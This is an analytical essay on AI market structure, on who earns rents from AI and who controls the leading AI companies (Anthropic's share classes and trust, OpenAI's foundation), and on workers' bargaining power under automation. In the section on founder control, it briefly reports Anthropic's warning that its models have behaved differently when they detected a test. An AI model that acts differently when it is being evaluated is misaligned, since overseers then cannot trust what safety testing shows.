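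The MIT economist Catherine Tucker wrote the published response, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025). In an interview for Technology Policy Institute's *Monetizing AI* (2025), she said that the fear of a monopolist taking all the gains after workers have lost their jobs depends on how companies charge for AI. People with this fear tend to imagine a monthly subscription whose price can rise forever. She compared them to observers in the late 1990s who expected Microsoft to charge companies such as Disney huge sums for a place in its browser's menu of "channels". The channels soon disappeared, and advertising paid for most of the internet.

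Tucker is right that economists often guess wrongly about business models, but a service that is free to its users can still make its owners very rich, because advertisers pay instead. Her point is therefore more reassuring for consumers than for people worried about concentrated power. Athey and Scott Morton also study AI sold to businesses, which Tucker treats as a separate case. In that case, she says, the outcome depends on how much competition there is among the sellers of AI and among the firms that buy it.

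### The case against an AI monopoly

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, doubt that one seller, or even a few, could keep such power. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. They accept that training a model is expensive and each use of it is cheap, but argue that training costs are small enough compared with the market that several companies could afford them. By their rough figures, a developer might spend $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering users' requests, and take in more than $10 billion.

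Their strongest argument is that building the best model in the world costs a great deal, but matching it six months later costs much less. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a $1 billion model for $125 million two years later. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a company that spends a tenth as much gets a model that is only somewhat worse.

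In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model far better than the original GPT-4, and reported that it cost just over $5 million to train. GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out its research, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

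V3 is an open-weight model, which means that its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Such models limit what the leaders can charge, in the same way that the runner-up limited the best singer to 50 cents. A leading developer can charge monopoly prices only for work that no open-weight model can do. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of input for its o3 model and only $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. (The price of a finished task may have fallen by less, because a model that reasons at length uses more tokens.)

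They also reject the idea that the company with the most users will collect the most data and so build the best model. Developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, which depends much more on good problems and ways to check the answers than on records of users' chats. Korinek and Vipra had already said that such records were not the main source of improvement, so the two sides are close on this point.

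Finally, new companies have overtaken leading ones before, and customers' tastes differ. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the invention behind modern language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Some people prefer Claude's manner and others prefer ChatGPT's, and many may go on paying for both. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust action at this stage, because the large platforms compete with one another and with specialised developers.

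This is a good case against a permanent monopoly, but it has two weak points. First, staying at the frontier costs more than one training run, since a developer also pays for researchers and failed experiments, and has to start again within months. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies lose a lot of money for this reason, and a newcomer would have to bear similar losses. Second, followers depend on somebody continuing to give good models away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta released its Llama models freely because it earned its money from advertising and had started too far behind to sell them. A company that gives models away for reasons like these can decide to stop.

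A six-month lead may also be worth more than it sounds. If the newest models can do a week's engineering work and open models can do only a day's, most of the money may be in work that only the newest models can do. The leader's extra profits would then last only a few months, but whichever company was ahead would earn new ones.

### Enormous companies with tiny profits

Goldstein and Salib also describe a future in which AI companies are huge but not especially profitable. World output grows by 10 per cent a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045, about six times today's level. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, and together they have automated about 6 per cent of the economy. Competition holds their profit margins to 1 per cent, as in US grocery stores, so each earns $100 billion, a smaller share of world output than Google earns today. Nearly all the gains go to customers,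 and wealth inequality may fall.

The result depends heavily on the assumed margin. At 20 per cent, the four companies would together earn $8 trillion a year instead of $400 billion. Goldstein and Salib present the scenario as one of many possibilities and accept that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could take the gains instead.

Even in their version, the four companies are immensely powerful. Each would have revenue equal to about 1.5 per cent of world output, and much of the economy would stop if any one of them withdrew its service. Thin margins would leave the owners less to spend on influence, but the managers would still decide what the models do. Price competition can therefore break the second link of the argument, about income, without dispersing control over AI.

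### Firms that use AI

Gains might also concentrate among the companies that buy AI. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) studied this by comparing industries, using job advertisements and the accounts of US companies, in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They measured a firm's AI adoption by the share of its job advertisements that listed AI skills.

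Where this share rose by one standard deviation more than elsewhere between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm's share of its industry's sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Firooz and colleagues built a model to explain the change. Adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt it first. As AI gets cheaper, large firms use more of it and take sales from everyone else. But smaller firms start to adopt it too, and win some of those sales back. In the model, concentration rises until about 15 per cent of firms use AI, then falls. Around 18 per cent of US firms used it in the winter of 2025–26, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall from here.

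That forecast is uncertain. When fitted to the US economy, the model put adoption at 15.2 per cent, almost exactly at the turning point, so a small error could reverse the prediction. Counting job advertisements for AI specialists also misses firms that only buy a chatbot subscription. Markups kept rising with AI adoption in both periods, by roughly 4 to 5 per cent for each standard deviation increase in adoption, so small firms may be catching up on sales without much reducing what large firms earn on each sale.

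The model explains little about AI developers themselves, because it is based on the assumption that new developers enter until their profits only just cover the cost of entry. Korinek and Vipra doubt that assumption.

### Which companies earn the rent in 2026?

High revenue is weak evidence of economic rent, because a company can spend more than it takes in. OpenAI was on course to take in more than $13 billion in 2025. By March 2026, its revenue was running at over $25 billion a year and Anthropic was narrowing the gap, according to reports that Goldstein and Salib cite. These figures suggest two strong competitors. The leading developers were also still making large losses.

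Investors evidently expect AI companies' profit margins to rise well above a grocer's. In February 2026 they valued Anthropic at $380 billion. At a grocer's margin of 1 per cent, the company would need revenue of $1.9 trillion a year to give them a 5 per cent return. Many investors in the early internet also expected high margins and were disappointed.

Goldstein and Salib have been right so far that followers can stay close behind the leaders. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese developers, are still only some months behind. But OpenAI turned customers away in September because it lacked computing capacity, which sellers in a price war don't usually do. While computing power is this scarce, much of the rent should go to its suppliers.

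Chip profits fit that explanation. Goldstein and Salib note that demand for the most advanced chips is still rising and that Nvidia's margins remain high. Some of the profit is a fair return on decades of research, but part of it is probably rent, because few other companies supply these chips.

Nvidia's position may not last. Google, AMD and Intel all want a larger share of the chip market, and Amazon and Microsoft have been designing their own chips. Nvidia's income also depends on AI developers that spend more than they earn. Nvidia and Amazon were among the investors in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026, so suppliers are partly financing their own customers. If users never pay enough to cover the developers' costs, chip profits will fall.

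The cloud companies probably earn some rent too, since they own scarce data centres, but they have to buy many of their chips at Nvidia's prices. Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look much more concentrated than AI models, though they leave both markets out of their main argument. Companies that build applications on those models are in a weaker position unless they have customers or data that others can't reach. The rising markups that Firooz and colleagues found suggest that some established firms that use AI keep part of the gain.

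The company most likely to be earning economic rent sells chips, while the developers who make the alignment choices are losing money or just beginning to find out whether they can make a profit. A supplier can still influence those choices by buying shares in a developer or deciding who gets scarce computing power. When Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider and had begun to build competing models, Korinek and Vipra thought Microsoft had enough leverage to strangle OpenAI.

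## Who holds the votes in the leading AI companies?

Several leading AI companies have sold claims on their profits without the usual voting rights, so one can infer little about who makes the decisions from figures on who receives the returns.

Anthropic's share offering of November 2026 is the clearest case. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion ordinary shares at $83 each. Seven chip and cloud companies paid another $26.0 billion for shares without votes. All these buyers together can't outvote the company's seven founders, who own roughly a tenth of it.

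### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

The preliminary prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
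| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which is based on the final prospectus, reports that the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and the trust elects four. The only Class F share carries a majority of the general vote, however much new stock Anthropic issues. Buyers of Class A shares therefore can't normally change the result of the general vote, "regardless of how they vote", as Anthropic warns them.

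The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their share of the vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company. The seven founders together therefore own about 10 per cent. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holding. After doing so, they will own about 2 per cent of Anthropic and still have 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

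Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic but have no vote on its directors. Zinner puts their stakes at 14.6 and 13.4 per cent respectively, which together entitle them to about 28 per cent of any profits that Anthropic pays out. Counting the extra shares that the underwriters bought lowers each stake by about a tenth of a percentage point.

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F share's votes. If no majority agrees, those votes follow the split among Class A holders, so public investors decide only when the founders are divided. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company. But *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founders can also name ranked successors in confidence, so investors may not know who the successors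 are.

Outside investors also lost a seat on the board in the offering. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the earlier arrangement, in which holders of preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, and common shareholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The founders' share now decides all three seats.

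### The trust that elects the majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the offering. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

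Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Before appointing someone, they must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders helped select the first trustees. None of this gives the founders a veto over new trustees, but the trust is less separate from them than the word "independent" suggests.

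In principle, the trustees could replace their four directors with people willing to dismiss Dario Amodei. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so they don't approve training runs or edit Claude's constitution. It is unclear whether management must ask the board before releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he saw no explicit requirement to do so in the prospectus.

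The trust also has to fill its seats to keep its majority. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the arrangement as letting the founders overrule the trust together with the employees, but not alone. The employees' Class E shares matter here. They carry no vote on ordinary business, but Popular AI describes them as giving a vote on specified protections. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

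According to earlier accounts, investors held this power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The September charter contained no such provision, according to loops, which inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. In late October, the trust's terms were still undisclosed, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

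The founders need employees' support to remove the trust, which makes it harder to do quietly. This requirement protects the trust less if employees side with the founders, since many also own stock and may think a cautious trustee is costing them money.

### How the other companies compare

Directors' legal duties depend on the type of company. In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of ordinary corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) explains that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed his AI company, xAI, before going public in June 2026.

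| Company | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | Directors' duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors and the founders' share decides three | The board | Balance profit against the public benefit and the people affected |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The board, whose members the foundation can replace | The same kind of balance |
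| Alphabet | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a narrow majority of votes | The board | To shareholders |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | To shareholders |
| SpaceX | Shareholders; Musk's shares carry extra votes | Difficult for anyone to do against Musk's votes | To shareholders |

Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15 per cent of Meta's shares but has enough votes to replace the board he answers to as chief executive. Larry Page and Sergey Brin no longer run Alphabet, but its chief executive answers to them and they could replace him.

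The duty to balance interests leaves directors a lot of room. They can defend either a costly delay or a fast release as good for the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so most of the people an AI model affects cannot.

OpenAI's foundation owns 26 per cent of the company but can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. These powers come from an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the non-profit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. The agreement may not be permanent. One critic told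 Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify it in order to go public at a good price.

Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI shows that a board's formal power can have little lasting effect. The board was entitled to dismiss him as chief executive, and did so on November 17, 2023. Four days later he was back, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors who had no vote, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review concluded that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of a dispute over safety. The episode is therefore evidence of who could prevail in a fight over control, but not of whether the same people would have resisted a decision to delay a dangerous model.

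### Influence through contracts

Investors without votes can still have leverage if they also supply something the company needs. Five of the seven companies that bought Anthropic's non-voting shares in November already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google supplies, finances and owns shares in Anthropic, and competes with it through its Gemini models. Anthropic could request a further $20 billion of financing from Google, subject to conditions, and Google's $10 billion share purchase in November halved that amount. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic put AMD's chips into use, and it counted its $2.5 billion purchase towards that promise.

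Lenders and guarantors have a stake too. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of the suppliers' filings, reports that another company bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic, and carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The analysis also describes an agreement for SpaceX to sell Anthropic computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk's SpaceX could therefore withdraw capacity worth $15 billion a year from a direct competitor of xAI, although it would lose the revenue.

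Zinner describes contract rights that govern when Anthropic can draw financing, which deliveries unlock payments and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. He adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Nobody has documented a supplier using such a right to change how Claude behaves or when Anthropic releases a model. Korinek and Vipra likewise judged that Microsoft once had the leverage to strangle OpenAI, but they didn't report that Microsoft had used it.

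Contracts can influence a company's decisions even if nobody threatens it, because it still has to pay what it owes. Anthropic has committed to paying about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Payments that large relative to revenue give a company a strong reason to keep releasing models that customers will pay for.

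The offering relieves much of this pressure for the next year or so. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds, more than enough to pay that year's commitments. The cash would help less if a supplier withdrew scarce chips, because Anthropic might not be able to buy replacements quickly at any price.

### Who owns American shares?

Company ownership in general is very unequal. According to figures that Trammell and Patel cite, an average American household in the richest 1 per cent owns about 2,700 times as much public stock as an average household in the poorer half. If AI companies paid $100 billion to American households in proportion to the public stock they own, the richest 1 per cent would receive $54 billion and the poorer half would share $1 billion.

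Voting power is even more concentrated than ownership, because people who own shares through a pension or an index fund usually leave the voting to the fund's managers. Founder shares, which carry extra votes, then remove most of those managers' influence. In 2025, 41 per cent of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years, according to data that Lichtenberg cites.

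Spreading the money more widely wouldn't necessarily spread control. Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund that can give to charities or support its mission in other ways. The founders' pledges would add about $112 billion. Over $180 billion would then be set aside for purposes other than private wealth, but the founders would keep their majority of the general vote.

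### Protection or unaccountable power?

Supporters of founder control say it protects a company's mission from investors who want faster profits. As Gadinis describes the argument, directors who put the public interest first could wait out a fall in the share price. In the letter that opens the prospectus, the founders say they held back their most capable model until they had adequate safeguards, giving up "substantial revenue". Founder control needn't be bad for investors. Technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, but this may be because founders of the most promising companies find it easier to insist on extra votes.

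Anthropic decided to hold back a model in the spring of 2026, months before the founders' share existed and while investors still elected a director. The decision is therefore weaker evidence for the share than it seems. It shows that the founders were willing to give up revenue, but not that they needed 50.1 per cent of the vote to do so.

Critics object that the people in control aren't accountable. Wise argues that public shareholders can't replace the founders, so they have to take the founders' fitness on faith. Gadinis is more sympathetic but thinks that governance alone can't ensure the company keeps its promises, because in corporate scandals from Enron to FTX, insiders knew of the failures well before anyone else. Anthropic warns that its monitoring misses some uses of its models, and that the models have behaved differently when they detected a test. A trustee who depends on management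 for information may learn of a problem too late to act.

Votes also can't protect a company from its competitors. Anthropic's founders can ignore an impatient shareholder much more easily than a better model from OpenAI. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, and that it won't slow down alone.

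The Class F share would shield any decision its holders make from shareholders, including one by four founders to put growth ahead of caution. The trust could still resist through its four directors, unless the founders persuaded the employees to help overrule the trust.

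## What say do workers lose when AI can do their work?

Shareholders and directors hold the formal power in AI companies, yet OpenAI's staff helped to reverse a decision of its board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Workers in any industry can use that threat only while their employer needs them. A short formula from bargaining theory gives an idea of how much they can get:

wage = outside option + share × surplus

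The surplus is the most the employer would pay minus the least the worker would accept. Suppose a worker produces output worth 100, could earn 40 elsewhere and splits the surplus evenly with her employer. The surplus is 60, so she earns 70 and the employer keeps 30.

Now suppose AI can do the same work for 50. The employer won't pay her more than that, so the surplus shrinks to 10 and her wage falls to 45. She keeps her job and all her tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that workers lose rents when firms automate well-paid jobs, but here the threat of automation alone cuts her rent from 30 to 5. If other employers buy the same AI and her outside option drops to 30, she earns 40.

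The same arithmetic limits what workers can demand about technology. If staff want a veto over monitoring software, and respecting it would cost the employer 20 per worker, an employer without AI can grant the veto, keep paying 70 and still make 10 per worker. Once AI can do the work for 50, the employer can make 50 per job by replacing them. Workers couldn't get the veto even by cutting their pay to 40, because the employer would then make only 40 per job.

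These figures assume the employer can bring in AI immediately. A company that needs a year to install it would still lose a lot in a strike, so workers keep some leverage until the AI is ready.

### Knowledge that workers carry in their heads

Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* that know-how gives an employee bargaining power only until a company can put it into a machine. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) develop this idea in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, starting from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. Hayek pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns a particular place and moment, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty. No planner could collect it all, so the people on the spot had to make the decisions.

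Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn this into a model of who should own what. A café needs premises and knowledge of the neighbourhood's tastes, and each is useless without the other. In a two-party version that Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented at a workshop, the café's manager and the franchise's headquarters each get what they could earn alone, plus half of the extra gained by working together. (Hitzig listed OpenAI as one of her affiliations there.) Suppose the café earns 100 if they work together, and either could earn 40 alone if it had both the premises and the knowledge.

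| Owner of the premises | Holder of the knowledge | Manager gets | Headquarters gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Manager | 70 | 30 |
| Headquarters | Manager | 50 | 50 |
| Headquarters | Headquarters | 30 | 70 |

The first row repeats the bargaining formula, with the manager's own café as her outside option. In the second row, neither side can run the café without the other, while in the third, headquarters could keep running it without her.

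Ownership also affects how hard people try. A manager who owns her café has more reason to study local tastes, because she still benefits from the effort if she falls out with the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that while the knowledge stays in her head, the café earns more in total if she owns the premises too, because owning them strengthens her incentive without changing headquarters' incentive.

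AI can make such knowledge transferable. Companies can digitise old records, train models on transcripts of experts at work, and find patterns that no person had noticed. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the premises, and whether it should do so depends on two quantities. The coordination gain, λ, is the number of times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs several cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of that effort's value, before any coordination gain, that she could realise without headquarters. With two managers, central ownership yields more in total if

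λ > 1 + 3α

The 3 comes from how the model divides the gains. Each party gets the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. This gives a weight of one half to what a manager can do alone and one sixth to what she can do with only headquarters. Central ownership removes the first and multiplies the second by λ, so it strengthens her incentive only if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' incentive is stronger under central ownership either way.

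If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone, central ownership wins when coordination raises the value of her effort by more than 60 per cent. If she could realise half, the threshold is 150 per cent. Central ownership can also win below these thresholds when headquarters' own investment matters a great deal.

Headquarters must also be able to digest what it learns. For N managers, of whom headquarters can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

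λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

A chain of 100 similar cafés might have a coordination gain of 1.7 and local autonomy of 0.2. If headquarters can follow 50 cafés, the threshold is about 2.4, so the gain is too small. The chain meets the condition once headquarters can follow 71. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to quickly raise K, the number of units headquarters can follow, because a model can take in hundreds of pages at once and look up the rest.

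The model identifies the arrangement that produces the most and assumes the parties choose it together. A manager who owned her café could therefore ask for a good price before giving it up. Most employees own no such asset, and a firm that trains AI on their work may pay them nothing for what it learns.

### Has control moved to the centre?

In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said its co-founder, Debbi Fields. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to choose which items each store stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growth of large chains. The four biggest US retailers had less than 15 per cent of sales in the 1970s and have more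 than 40 per cent now. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from over half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017.

Only the two company histories show local managers losing the power to make decisions. The sales figures are weaker evidence, because a chain can grow while leaving its managers plenty of discretion. Nearly all of this also happened before modern AI. Firooz and colleagues found no link between AI adoption and the largest firms' market share after 2019. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to test whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions.

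They also concede that some decisions will stay local. AI does worse on rare cases with little data, a controller on Earth can't steer a Mars rover in real time, and the law may still require a human doctor or pilot. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb argues in reply that AI could also move control away from the centre. In a franchise, much of the knowledge that is hard to write down is held at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers the local work. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without the franchise. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it, and notes that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative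 AI by late 2024. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also move away from the centre, but still expect control to centralise where local decisions depend heavily on one another.

Goldfarb argues, in effect, that AI can improve a worker's outside option. If the worker in the first example could earn 60 on her own with AI, she would turn down the 45 her employer now offers and leave. She would earn more than if she stayed, though less than the 70 she earned before. But she would have no say in what her former employer does, and she would depend on whoever supplies the AI. Goldfarb expects power to spread only if AI is widely available, which competition between several models would help to ensure.

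Sam Altman expects one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as centralisation, while Goldfarb suggests it may be decentralisation. Many such companies would spread power among owners, but none would have employees who could object to what the owner was doing.

### Three agreements about machines

Some workers have bargained directly over machines, with very different results. In 1960, dockworkers on the US Pacific coast sold employers the right to automate. Their union had rules on how much cargo a sling could carry, how many men made up a gang and how often they handled the same load. In the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the union gave up the rules that stood in the way of labour-saving machines, and employers no longer had to hire men they didn't need. Some limits remained. For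 example, employers couldn't speed up the work to an onerous pace, and they had to keep four men in a ship's hold when they brought in machinery.

In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund guaranteed registered men a minimum number of paid hours a week if new methods reduced their work, and paid for other benefits. The agreement covered the coast from Bellingham, Washington, to San Diego, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*.

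The union got this money because its work rules kept employers from making full use of new equipment, but it could sell those rules only once. The guarantee covered men who were already registered, so people who joined later got neither the old rules nor the guarantee. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that by early 2025 the only fully autonomous cranes in US ports were on the West Coast, where the same union had agreed to them.

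In 2023, Hollywood's writers bargained over pay and credit for work that involves AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, first proposed that studios should not use AI to write or rewrite writers' material. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology, according to Vice. The writers went on strike on May 2, and the two sides reached a tentative agreement on September 24, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*.

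The contract lets studios use AI but takes away much of the saving. According to WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay has to treat her as the first writer and can't pay her the lower fee for a rewrite. It also has to tell her if any material it gives her comes from AI, and it can't make her use AI. These terms raise the cost of the substitute in the bargaining formula.

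The writers' leverage came from striking for nearly five months when studios probably couldn't have got usable scripts from AI alone. Their 2026 contract keeps the earlier protections and requires studios to notify the union when they license scripts for training commercial AI systems. The notice must disclose any payment to writers, but the new clause doesn't give writers a veto over the deals.

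Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won the strictest limits. Their contract with the employers' alliance, USMX, bans fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction", until the end of September 2030. It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. An employer has to agree staffing levels with the union before buying other new technology. If local talks fail after 120 days, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, so the union can delay partial automation but can't always stop it. An employer that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day, and the union can withhold labour if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation.

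Fortune (2025) reported that a three-day strike in October 2024 had won the workers a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, but that the truce depended on reaching a deal over automation by January 15. Nearly 99 per cent of the members who voted approved the final contract, Fortune later reported.

The dockworkers could close ports that handle much of the country's trade, and politicians of both parties helped them. President Biden declined to use his legal power to intervene in the strike, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, supported the union against automation. The union's leader, Harold Daggett, gave Trump "full credit" for the deal. Such support may not last, and Trump has since promised never to stifle AI.

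Labor Notes also explains that port employers want automated equipment partly to "blunt the effect of job actions", so they have a reason to automate even if a crane costs as much as the people it replaces. Three East Coast terminals already use cranes that do part of their work without human input. The contract allows more of these cranes, provided each has at least one operator while the terminal is serving both ships and lorries.

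### Is AI the problem, or weak workers?

Most workers have no union that can close a port. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute (2026), a research group that favours stronger unions, think this lack of power matters far more than AI does. They argue that technology mostly sets the pace of growth, while policies and institutions determine who gets the gains. In their view, American workers were badly placed before AI arrived, and the remedy is to make organising easier, improve social insurance and keep unemployment low. Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026), in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, likewise describe the rush to adopt AI as a series of deliberate economic decisions by companies, helped by policies that have stripped workers of protections.

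In the formula, these remedies raise the worker's share of the surplus or her outside option. Without AI, a stronger union that raised her share from a half to four fifths would lift her wage from 70 to 88. With AI available for 50, the same change would lift her wage only from 45 to 48, and no increase in her share could take it above 50. Ordinary bargaining power therefore adds much less to her wage when the substitute is cheap. A right to keep the substitute out, like the one in the port contract, would restore her wage to 70 for as long as the right lasted.

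How far this answers the Economic Policy Institute depends on how many jobs AI can do cheaply. Its economists see little evidence so far that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. If that continues, the surplus in most jobs will stay large, and they will be right to concentrate on how workers and employers divide it. When asked what to do if they were wrong, they said the owners of AI would get the benefits and ownership itself would have to be redistributed.

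### Staff inside AI companies

The people who build AI have had unusual bargaining power, because several companies want to hire them and few others can do the job. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The contract was small, so giving it up hurt Google much less than losing engineers would have.

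The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon found other contractors. In February 2025, Google also dropped its promise about weapons. Staff who win a concession by threatening to leave can lose it once the company no longer fears their leaving, unless they get it into a contract, as the dockworkers did.

In the revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. They could easily leave because Microsoft had offered them jobs. If they had left, OpenAI would have had almost nobody to run its models.

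The revolt also shows that staff power does not necessarily lead to caution. OpenAI's employees used their leverage against a non-profit board whose duty was to the company's mission, not to investors. Many of the employees also owned stakes they would soon be able to sell at a high price.

In autumn 2026, several people resigned from leading AI companies over safety. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. A single resignation seldom deprives a company of much labour, and its main effect is to alert the public. Bengio's proposal would put more pressure on a company if a large part of a research team left together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do. If only the most worried people leave, the company keeps most of its capacity and loses the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision.

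### If AI does the research

AI companies are automating their own work too, and could eventually need few of the people who now have this leverage. At Google DeepMind, AI did most of the work on 91 per cent of code changes in September 2026, up from about 44 per cent in April, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October.

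The two percentages are compatible because engineers have moved from writing code to directing how it is written. Google still needs them, so for now they can refuse to help. But the 88 per cent figure doesn't measure how many engineers the company needs or how long each one spends on a change. It also covers only code, and much of research is choosing which experiments to run.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, and AI lets each do the work of five. If 800 of them walk out, the remaining 200 can still do as much as the whole staff did before AI, so the developer could survive a walkout that would once have closed it. But a competitor with 1,000 researchers and equally good AI would now be working five times as fast as the developer. Competition therefore gives staff some leverage, because a walkout would still set their employer back badly.

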